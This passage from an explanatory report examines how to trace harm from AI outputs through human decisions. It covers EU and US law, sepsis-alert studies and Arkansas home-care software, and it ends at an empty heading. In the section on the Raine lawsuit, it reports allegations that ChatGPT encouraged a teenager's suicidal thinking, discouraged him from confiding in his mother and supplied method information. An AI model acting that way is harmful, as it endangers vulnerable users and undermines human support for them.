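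*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would slow the loop, but it can't supply the missing information if nobody in the group still gets treatment. The most valuable records are those of patients whose doctors treated them despite a poor prediction, and a hospital that strictly follows its model will have no such records.

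### Harm without a decisive output

Sometimes a system does harm through thousands of outputs, none of which matters by itself. Suppose a doctor reads scans with software for five years, and her accuracy without it falls from 70% to 60%. If any one of those readings had not happened, her accuracy would have fallen just as far. One day the software is down, and she misses a clot she would once have caught. An investigator who traces the harm back from the patient will find no output, since the software returned nothing that day and nobody expected it to.

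This is partly a problem of scale, because the cause is five years of use and the effect is a lower rate of correct readings. The evidence therefore has to come from comparing doctors. A hospital could test its doctors without the software before it arrives and every year afterwards, and compare their results with those of doctors who never had it. If its doctors' accuracy fell by ten percentage points more than the other doctors' did, each 1,000 scans they read without the software would contain about 100 extra errors. That would establish harm from the software even though no investigator could connect a particular reading to a particular patient. The scan forecast would also need correcting, because it treated doctors' unaided accuracy as fixed.

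A degraded information environment is harder still, because it affects almost everyone and may leave no unaffected group for comparison. Allmendinger and colleagues describe changes to Google's search algorithms in 2024 that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The outlets' lost visitors and revenue are fairly easy to trace, given their records from before the change. It is harder to trace the loss to a reader who never learned of a story, because she doesn't know what she missed and one more article would probably not have changed anything she did.

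Companies also disclose less about diffuse harms. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risk warnings that companies must publish for US investors. The warnings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for only 2% of harms to the information environment, democratic processes or the distribution of power. The researchers argue that this is because no single victim can hold a company to account for a harm that falls on everyone. The figures don't measure how common these harms are, but they suggest that an analyst should not expect to find evidence of them in company filings.

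Hoffmann's incident study also excludes AI's energy consumption and how overreliance on AI affects education. The databases contain few such harms, but that does not show the harms are small.

### Systems that work as intended

Hoffmann gives Starbucks' scheduling software as an example of integration harm, which occurs when a working system does not fit its setting. The software arranged employees' shifts according to predicted customer numbers. Schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and weekly hours varied dramatically. This made employees' incomes unstable and their lives outside work hard to plan. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company intended any of this. The software was designed primarily to save money and did not account for employees' need for predictable hours.

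Looking for a wrong output would not reveal the harm here, because the forecasts may have been excellent, and better ones might have made the hours vary even more. Finding the harm requires another baseline, such as the previous way of arranging shifts, or the same forecasts with a rule that staff must get two weeks' notice. The second comparison is more useful to Starbucks because it separates the effect of the forecasting from the effect of the short notice.

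Tracing the harm from a single schedule would also be misleading, because one late change is a nuisance, but a year of them can make it impossible to arrange child care or take a second job. The most important action is the earlier decision about what the software should optimise, and no output prompted that decision.

In Chicago, the people harmed had no connection with the AI system's outputs. The police introduced ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire, in 2016. According to a 2024 evaluation that Hoffmann cites, the system led to about 70 dispatches a day, a twofold increase. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911 and were less likely to make an arrest. This would have happened even if every gunfire alert had been correct, because officers answering alerts were not available for 911 calls.

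A chain can describe the Chicago harm if it runs from the alerts, through the dispatchers' use of officers, to a delayed response elsewhere. But an investigator who looked only at what happened after each alert would miss the callers who waited longer for help. Hoffmann recommends assessing a system's effects before deployment and consulting the people it will affect. Here, that would have meant asking who would lose officers' time.

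### How hindsight narrows the story

Once people know how something ended, the ending seems easier to predict than it was. Typing "R" near Cali looks reckless to anyone who knows about the mountain, but the pilot's chart gave R as the code. Leveson found that most reports on recent aerospace accidents involving software stopped after assigning blame, usually to the operators, and did not explain why they had made their errors.

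Chains make this worse because they contain only the path that events took. A chain from a misread scan to an untreated clot does not show where a colleague might have looked at the scan or the patient might have recovered. It helps to sketch those branches, as risk assessors do in an event tree, but the investigator also needs cases that ended differently.

The scan forecast shows which cases to choose. In 350 of its cases, the software is wrong and the doctor would otherwise have been right. She follows the software in 124 of them and resists it in 226. Twelve patients come to harm, and those are the files that reach an investigator. Suppose the doctor spent less than a minute on the images in all 12. Haste is a poor explanation of why she followed the software if she was just as quick in the 226 cases where she resisted it.

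Investigators can also reduce hindsight bias by giving reviewers each file as it stood before anyone knew the outcome, mixed with files from patients who did well. Reviewers can then judge what a reasonable doctor would have done with that information. Some hindsight remains, because reviewers may guess why they were asked to look, but this is much better than asking whether a doctor whose patient died should have been more careful. Investigators who prefer STPA need the same precaution, because a missing safeguard is just as easy to spot after an accident.

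### One path through a larger graph

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) extends these objections to regulation, arguing that laws which sort AI systems by risk assume simple causes, stable boundaries and predictable responses. But companies adapt, and may split up or rebrand a system to avoid a "high-risk" label. Pressure on one use may also push the harm into another that regulators watch less closely. Paz therefore wants regulators to treat each rule as an intervention in a changing system, simulate its effects and revise it as they learn.

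Paz argues mostly from the general properties of complex systems, so how often regulation displaces harm still has to be measured. Paz's conclusion is also more compatible with chains than the criticism suggests. "Complexity does not negate causality; it complicates it", Paz writes. The paper recommends structural causal models, the same kind of equations that represent the two links in the scan case.

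In such a model, a chain is one path through a larger graph. The path from reading to doctor to patient can be real even though many other causes lead into it, and adding them does not cancel the reading's effect. For example, staff shortages might make the doctor more likely to accept the reading, and a sales target might explain why the vendor released the software early.

But leaving them out can distort the estimate if one of them affects both the action and the harm. A staff shortage would do this if it also meant that nurses checked patients less often. An analyst therefore needs enough of the wider graph to find such causes, even when the question is about only one patient.

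The reply is weakest when people change their behaviour in response to the analysis. Estimates of how often doctors follow an alert may be useless after the hospital starts punishing those who ignore it. Simulation can help explore such reactions, but it depends on assumptions about how people will adapt, so Paz values it more for revealing unintended consequences than for prediction.

### Signs that an analyst should change model

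Some of these problems are visible early in a trace, before much work has gone into the wrong model:

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| Removing any one output changes nothing, but removing the system would | compare groups with and without the system |
| Every output was correct, yet people are worse off | change the baseline and examine the decision to deploy |
| The people harmed were never the subject of an output | follow the staff, money or time that the system redirected |
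| Outcomes shaped by the system become its training data | add dates to the causal graph, and find patients treated against the prediction |
| The same harm returns after each fix, with different people involved | use STPA to look for missing control and feedback |
| Every step looks inevitable | add cases that ended well, and hide the outcome from reviewers |

When a harm keeps growing because its effects feed back into its causes, a list of causes may not be enough to explain it. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, propose using system dynamics, which models how quantities such as workload and trust influence one another over time. For example, a hospital might respond to missed sepsis cases by making its alarm more sensitive. The extra false alarms would lead staff to ignore more alerts and miss more cases, and managers could respond by making the alarm more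 sensitive again. An investigator who traced each missed case separately might endorse every one of these adjustments.

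## How law and regulation treat the human decision between output and harm

A regulator who collects incident reports wants to hear about a probable connection between a system and a harm early, before anyone has proved it. A court deciding whether a defendant should pay also considers whether the harm was foreseeable and whether somebody else's decision broke the causal chain. Risk classification happens before anyone has been harmed and determines whether strict rules apply to the system. The same decision by a doctor can therefore make no difference to whether an incident is reported, defeat a claim for damages, or help keep a product exempt from the strict rules.

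### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
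- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets this with a but-for test. The incident is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or would probably not have occurred. Causation can be indirect, and in all four of the draft's examples it runs through a human decision. But passing the causal test does not always make a case reportable:

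| Example in the draft | Human action | Other conditions for a report |
|---|---|---|
| wrong analysis of a medical image | doctor makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision | if the system is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights |
| patient wrongly classified as low risk | doctor misses a condition that would have been easy to identify | same limit for medical devices |
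| person wrongly flagged as unreliable by a credit score | lender refuses the loan | a breach of fundamental rights must be large in scale |
| qualified applicants discarded because of gender or ethnicity | employer considers only the remaining applications | same requirement of scale |

The two medical examples therefore illustrate causation well, but they are not typical of what providers will report under Article 73. Most software that analyses medical images is a medical device, and injuries from it fall under the separate reporting rules for devices. Those rules also cover mistakes that users make because of a device's ergonomic features, so they would fit a case in which a confusing screen led a doctor to misread a correct result.

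A single refused loan would probably not qualify either. The European Commission wants reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale, such as a credit system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. This threshold keeps authorities from receiving more reports than they can handle, but nobody has a duty to report until somebody notices the pattern.

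A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is ten days, and the provider must report even if it only suspects a causal link. The limit is two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure and for infringements that affect people in several countries. Providers can send an incomplete report and finish it later, so they don't need to test both links before reporting.

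#### Errors that users were expected to make

The draft also limits causation to cases where people use the system as intended or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and where the incident is not due to users' "unexpected errors".

This is hard to reconcile with the medical examples, because the doctor makes an error in both. The second is especially difficult. If the condition was easy to identify, a provider could argue that any competent doctor should have found it despite the low-risk label, and that her failure was therefore unexpected. The words "due to" also suggest that an incident has one real cause, whereas under the but-for test the wrong classification and the doctor's error can both be causes.

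The exclusion makes more sense if the emphasis is on "unexpected". The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse partly by what people can be expected to do, and people can be expected to accept some wrong outputs, as the dermatology physicians did. A provider that had measured how often its own users do this could hardly call the next error of this kind unexpected. On this reading, the exclusion would still cover a doctor who reads a correct output for one patient and then mistakenly treats another.

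The final wording matters because the provider makes the first judgement and benefits if the cause is user error. It is also badly placed to judge, since it has the system's logs but the hospital knows what the doctor did and what happened to the patient. Under the draft, hospitals and other deployers should inform the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident.

The draft also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance. Its examples include misclassifications and temporary downtime, so this description can cover an alert that never came because a server failed. It is harder to apply to a system that harms people while working exactly as planned, like Starbucks' scheduling software.

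Before informing the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule should help anyone who later traces the harm. The European Commission lists changes to log files, software updates and overwritten training data among the alterations to consider.

#### What applies now

The AI Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue this guidance. The consultation on the draft ran from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, so the exclusion for unexpected errors remains a proposal.

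The dates are more confusing. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates to 27 July. The amended text, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has these dates:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| general date, including Article 73 on incident reports | 2 August 2026 |
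| classification and main duties for listed uses, such as recruitment, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| classification and main duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III, but the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems is in Article 73, which belongs to Chapter IX. Read literally, that duty has applied since August 2026, although the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. A provider could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until December 2027 at the earliest. The deployers' duty to tell providers about incidents is also postponed, so a provider that wanted to report might never hear about the harm.

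Under the Omnibus, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will generally report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority.

### Liability and intervening acts

Someone who claims damages usually has to prove factual cause, which courts mostly decide with the but-for test, on the balance of probabilities. An English case from the 1960s, *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, shows how a claim can fail at the second link. A night watchman came to a hospital vomiting after drinking tea, and the doctor on duty sent him away without examining him. The tea contained arsenic, and he died. The doctor had been negligent, but the watchman's widow lost because he would probably have died even with prompt treatment.

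Factual causes go back indefinitely, so courts also limit which of them lead to liability. The harm generally has to be of a kind the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. A later act by someone else can also break the chain, and lawyers then call it an intervening act. Ordinary mistakes the defendant could have foreseen usually don't break it, while deliberate or reckless acts are more likely to. When either of two errors alone would have caused the harm, courts sometimes relax the but-for test, for much the same reasons that philosophers give when they discuss overdetermination.

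The vendor of the chest scan software would argue that the doctor's decision was an intervening act, because she is a trained professional who had the images and was free to disagree. The patient would reply that the vendor sold the software to influence this decision, so the doctor's reliance on it was foreseeable.

UK law has long dealt with a similar problem in physical goods. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the court held that a manufacturer is responsible to the consumer when there is no reasonable possibility that anyone will examine the product before it reaches the consumer. By analogy, a vendor has a better defence if it could reasonably expect the doctor to check each scan independently. The defence looks much weaker if the vendor's sales material promised that she would no longer need to.

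Since January 2026, California has barred one version of this defence by statute. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of other people, so the argument about the doctor is still available.

#### Two European answers to the problem of proof

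In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who claim that someone's fault in developing or using AI harmed them. It would have let courts presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output or failure to produce an output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output or failure led to the damage. The presumption therefore covered a step before the first link and would not have helped claimants prove the two links that run through a human action.

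The proposal left out cases in which a person merely took an AI's advice into account because, according to Recital 15, the damage could then be traced to a human act, so proving causation would be no harder than in a case without AI. This is correct about the second link, from the human act to the damage. Proving that an untreated clot killed a patient takes the same medical evidence whether a person or an AI misread the scan.

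It is much less convincing about the first link. In the Spanish simulation, most diagnoses that matched the assistant's wrong suggestion would probably have been the same without it, so a patient given one of them would find it very hard to prove that the suggestion changed the diagnosis. Proving the influence of a human colleague's advice is hard too, but a colleague can testify about what she said, while the company may already have deleted a chatbot's answer. These problems matter a great deal if the patient sues the company behind the advice, but not much if he sues only the doctor.

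The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, helps this kind of claimant more. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so which law governs a case can depend on the exact software version and its release date.

Under this directive, a claimant needs to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not show that anyone was at fault. Courts presume the causal link in two situations:

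- the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect
- the claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the link is likely

The defendant can rebut either presumption. If a court finds scan software defective because it systematically misses a certain kind of clot, and a patient with such a clot goes untreated and gets worse, his decline is the typical result of that defect. The court could therefore presume the whole causal path, including the doctor's reliance on the software. The manufacturer could then try to prove that the doctor would have withheld the drug even if the software had found the clot, because the patient had recently had a brain haemorrhage. The presumption thus moves the burden of proof to the manufacturer on the link for which patients usually have the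 least evidence.

The second presumption is less certain to help. It is hard to know what the doctor would have done with a correct reading, but the difficulty comes from her psychology, not the software's complexity. Courts will have to decide whether that is enough for the presumption to apply.

The directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing what it owes the injured person because a third party, such as the doctor, contributed to the damage. It allows a reduction if the injured person was at fault, which would matter for somebody like the bromide patient, who acted on an output himself. He would also face the obstacle that the new directive does not treat information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in the 2021 *Krone* case, finding that a newspaper was not a defective product even though a column gave wrong health advice, telling readers to leave grated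 horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer will count as information or as part of how the software performs.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover a refused loan or a lost job, so two of the four examples in the Article 73 draft fall outside it.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology, took another approach in a legal statement on AI harms published for consultation in January 2026. The statement proposes no presumptions and sets out how existing private law would deal with such harms. AI systems have no legal personality, so liability has to fall on a person or a company, and ordinary negligence principles determine which. An English patient who sues in negligence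 would therefore have to prove both links with the usual evidence. Courts can adapt this approach to each case, but the person harmed bears most of the risk that records are missing.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August, alleging negligence and a defective product. Unlike the doctors in the bromide case, both sides have records of the conversations, but they still disagree about what caused his death.

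In their complaint, the parents allege that their son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They allege that it encouraged his suicidal thinking, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that nothing ended the conversations or brought in a person who could help. In an amended complaint, they add that OpenAI used to tell its models to refuse to discuss suicide, but in 2024 replaced this with an instruction to stay in the conversation.

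OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer, filed in November 2025, it says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he told ChatGPT he had sought help from people around him and been ignored. It also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI attributes the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product, including getting around its safety measures, and cites terms of use that require minors to have a parent's consent.

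These defences concern different legal questions. His history of suicidal thoughts bears on factual cause, because it suggests that he might have died without ChatGPT. The misuse argument bears more on foreseeability and fault. Even if he broke the terms, a court can ask whether OpenAI should have expected a distressed teenager to do so. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold others liable for a suicide because they often treat it as an intervening act. They make exceptions, for example where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. The flagged messages matter to the parents' case partly because they suggest that OpenAI had warning.

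The baseline matters at least as much. If the comparison is with no ChatGPT at all, his earlier history is strong evidence for OpenAI, although it doesn't show that he would have died that spring. The parents' amended complaint suggests a narrower comparison, with a ChatGPT that still refused such conversations, which would isolate the design decision they criticise. But nobody can observe how he would have responded to a refusal. He might have turned to someone who could help, or to another website.

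California's usual test is whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, though it need not be the only cause. A jury could accept everything OpenAI says about the son's earlier suffering and still find that ChatGPT was a cause, if it believes he would probably have lived without the conduct his parents complain of. The 100 referrals to help don't settle that question, because ChatGPT can give good advice in one message and harmful advice in the next.

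### When a human decision lightens the rules

#### "Materially influencing" under the AI Act

The AI Act has two categories of high-risk system. One covers AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. The other covers uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, evaluating students and scoring people's credit.

Article 6(3) provides an exception to the second route. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, it must be intended for at least one of the following:

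1. a narrow procedural task
2. improving the result of a human activity that is already complete
3. detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
4. a preparatory task for an assessment

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, and must register the system. The exception would not cover the scan software if it were a medical device that needs an outside assessment, even if doctors carefully checked its readings.

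"Materially influencing" is a claim about the first link across all future decisions rather than in one past decision. Providers have to base it largely on the system's intended purpose, before they know how people will respond. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include in the intended purpose what a provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

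A person's involvement does not by itself make a system exempt. Freshfields explains that the Act requires human oversight for systems that are already high-risk, so having that oversight can't be what makes a system not high-risk. But the nature and degree of human involvement can support an argument that the system only prepares a decision. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that if several AI systems jointly have a material influence on a decision about someone, the draft treats them as one system. A provider therefore can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting a powerful tool into several modest ones.

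The exception for improving completed work seems the most doubtful given the evidence on reliance. The dermatology physicians had completed their answers before they saw the AI assistant's, yet they changed at least 133 of 736 from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A tool with the same effect on teachers' grades would change at least about one grade in six. Such a tool may be intended to improve completed work, but it is hard to see how its influence would not be material.

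The Act does not set a percentage at which influence becomes material, but a provider could still measure the influence by randomising access to the output. Any useful system would be expected to have some effect, so a provider that claims no material influence should also be able to explain what value the product has for buyers.

A company that argued before release that people would decide independently could repeat this claim in court and call their decisions intervening acts. But company files showing that users usually followed the output would undermine both arguments. The documentation that Article 6(3) requires is therefore worth asking for in any trace.

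#### Independent review under US rules

US law has a comparable exception for software that supports clinical decisions. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support health professionals or give them recommendations. The fourth condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

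The scan software fails the first condition, so the doctor's review cannot exempt it. A chatbot that advises patients fails the third. The exception is meant for software that, for example, reads a patient's notes, suggests a drug and shows the doctor the guideline and test results behind the suggestion.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The 2022 version warned that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on software, is more likely when the software gives a single answer or the user has little time. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its position on single answers. It now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

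This is sensible when only one treatment is reasonable. But the developer has to make that judgement in advance, and the patients most at risk are those for whom it is wrong.

The fourth condition requires only that the doctor be able to review the basis, not that she does so or that it helps her. The dermatology physicians could review the assistant's sources, but they usually gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. A developer would need a test with planted errors to show that review protects patients.

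## Healthcare: sepsis alerts and home-care hours

When hospital software warns that a patient may have sepsis, the doctor can order antibiotics, run more tests or ignore the warning, so the trace depends heavily on how clinicians respond. Arkansas used software to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get, and the nurses who assessed them could not change the result. The hard questions in that case are therefore about the state's earlier decisions and what happened to people who lost care.

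### Finding the patients whom clinicians missed

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research in which mortality from sepsis rose by 4% with each hour's delay in treatment. An alert helps only if it gets a patient treated sooner than she would have been without it.

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test in 2021, using 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a later review, gives the headline results: the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The counts behind those percentages are more useful for a trace:

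| Group | Hospitalisations |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| Sepsis | 2,552 |
| Flagged by the model | 6,971 |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 843 |
| Flagged, with sepsis, and no timely antibiotics | 183 |

The 183 patients in the last row are the ones the alert could have helped. Clinicians gave the other 660 flagged sepsis patients antibiotics on time, so the alert added little for them unless it prompted that treatment. Staff would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find one of the 183.

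The model also failed to flag 1,709 patients with sepsis. That is a serious weakness, but the number doesn't measure how many people were harmed, because clinicians could recognise sepsis without the model.

The model's first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so a high score could reflect a doctor's own suspicion of sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's performance fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. The commentary presents these figures as shares of cases identified, but they are probably AUC values, in which case 53% is barely better than chance.

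#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. To make the results comparable, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases among patients with a usable score.

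| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis patients without a usable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis patients flagged | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead over clinicians | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |

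The third row follows from the second. The model is unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count, so at Michigan it could flag only 60% of the remaining 70%.

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version beat it at every one. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when Wong and colleagues tested it against the moment clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which suggests that its predictions reflect more than what clinicians already suspected.

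But the median lead of several hours covers only patients whom the model flagged correctly, and clinicians may have treated many of them in time anyway. It therefore does not show how many patients would have gone untreated for too long without the alerts.

The study's definition of sepsis makes the missing number especially hard to find. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised was counted as not having it, so a correct alert about her was counted as a false alarm, even though her case is where an alert would have been most valuable. To find such patients, physicians would have to review the records of people who were flagged but never treated.

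### Missed alerts and ignored alerts

Suppose two patients die after receiving antibiotics too late. One patient's score never reached the alert threshold, while the other's triggered an alert that nobody opened. Their death certificates may be identical even though the delays had different causes.

For the patient who got no alert, the investigator asks whether a clinician would have responded to one and whether earlier treatment would have saved her. If both are true, the missing alert caused her death compared with a correct output. Compared with having no software, it caused her death only if it reassured somebody.

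The patient's unopened alert was correct, so the investigator has to explain why no one responded to it. *When the algorithm passes the test* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. When most alerts are false, ignoring any particular one is usually harmless, and staff may have learned to do so from earlier false alarms, as the systems analysis of the Dutch hospital's software anticipated.

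Lowering the threshold to catch more patients could make this worse. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

### Prompt confirmation and survival

The best-known evidence that sepsis alerts save lives concerns a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins. The main study, which Adams and colleagues published in 2022, covered more than 590,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025). The analysis of deaths included 6,877 patients with sepsis. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others. This was a relative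 reduction of 18.7%, which implies death rates of about 14.3% with confirmation within three hours and 17.6% without it.

Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow or absent ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. No one randomised which patients got a quick response. A clinician may confirm an alert quickly because the signs of sepsis are clear, or because the ward is quiet and every patient there gets better care.

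Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose prompt confirmation makes no difference to anyone. Of 1,000 flagged patients with sepsis, 600 have clear signs and 12% of them die. In the other 400, another serious illness confuses the picture and 22% die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the clear cases and 30% of the confusing ones:

| Response | Clear cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
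|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within three hours | 480 | 120 | 84 | 14% |
| Later or never | 120 | 280 | 76 | 19% |

Prompt confirmation now appears to reduce deaths by five percentage points, although it prevented none. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were. This would remove the bias to the extent that the records captured what made a case confusing. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians responded fastest to the patients closest to death.

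A rough calculation suggests that earlier antibiotics do not explain the whole difference. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that antibiotics came 1.85 hours sooner with a prompt response. If mortality rises by 4% per hour of delay, that would reduce deaths by about 7%. The study found a reduction of 18.7%, with a confidence interval starting at 9.4%. Fluids, closer monitoring and differences between the patients may account for some of the rest. The 4% figure may also reflect differences between patients, since researchers do not randomly assign people with sepsis to wait for treatment.

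Later accounts have sometimes dropped these qualifications. *When the algorithm passes the test* calls the study a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality". A hospital deciding whether to buy TREWS needs to compare it with its existing practice, which may already include an alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes one hospital that had used a simpler rule-based alert before TREWS.

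Randomised evidence supports the first link, from the alert to what clinicians do. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a cluster-randomised trial at one hospital in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. Faster treatment does not by itself show that the alert saved lives, just as better treatment plans did not establish better outcomes in the Kenyan clinic trial. Only three of the review's 11 studies examined anything beyond the accuracy of the predictions.

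### The sepsis record, and what to ask before buying

The two patients who died need separate records:

| Entry | Missed alert | Ignored alert |
|---|---|---|
| Output | no alert, despite developing sepsis | correct alert |
| Action | clinician starts antibiotics late | clinician leaves the alert unopened and starts antibiotics late |
| Harm | death that earlier treatment would have prevented | same |
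| Baseline | correct alert, or no software | prompt response, or the same alert after fewer false alarms |
| Evidence | score history, threshold, times of tests and orders | alert log, times of tests and orders, staffing, earlier false alarms |
| Weakest link | whether anyone would have responded to an alert | whether false alarms explain the lack of response |

In both cases, it is also uncertain whether earlier antibiotics would have saved this particular patient.

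Before buying the alert, a hospital should have asked how many patients it would find among those clinicians were treating too late. The hospital could have run the model for some months without showing clinicians the alerts, compared the time of each alert with the time of the first test or antibiotic order, and had physicians review the records of flagged patients whom nobody treated.

The 2021 Michigan figures show why the response rate matters more than accuracy. If clinicians had responded promptly to all 183 late-treated patients whom the model flagged, and if the whole 3.3-point difference from the TREWS study were a real benefit, about six deaths would have been prevented in 38,455 hospitalisations. With a 13% response rate, the expected number would be less than one. This estimate combines figures from different hospitals and systems, and staff may respond more often when a patient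 looks very ill. But a hospital could repeat the calculation with its own figures to see whether to spend money on a better model or on nurses to answer the alerts.

It should also have asked who would cover patients in the first hour, before the model has a blood count, and whether staff would take the lack of an alert during that hour as reassurance.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

ARChoices is an Arkansas programme that pays for aides to help disabled and frail elderly people live at home instead of in a nursing home. The money comes from Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. An aide may help someone get out of bed, wash, eat and use the toilet.

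Until the end of 2015, a state nurse decided how many hours of help each person needed, up to a limit. From January 2016, the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) placed the person in one of 23 groups. Each group had a set number of weekly hours, which the nurse could not change, as Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* explains. Legal Aid represented people who lost care, so this is one side's account, but the courts describe the change the same way. Some people had received 56 hours a week under the old system, but most could get fewer than 40 under the new one, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

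The state's rules fixed the first link, from the group to the hours, so it hardly needs testing. Experiments on physicians' reliance on language models don't help here, because a nurse could be certain that the result was wrong and the person would still lose the hours. She no longer reviewed the output, but she still had some influence over it, because she scored people on a scale from "independent" to "total dependence" and a different score could put someone in a different group.

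The federal Medicaid agency also limited the state's options. During the litigation, it told Arkansas in an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". The actions to trace are therefore the state's adoption of the algorithm, its choice of hours for each group, and its decision to apply both without phasing them in.

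#### What the courts established

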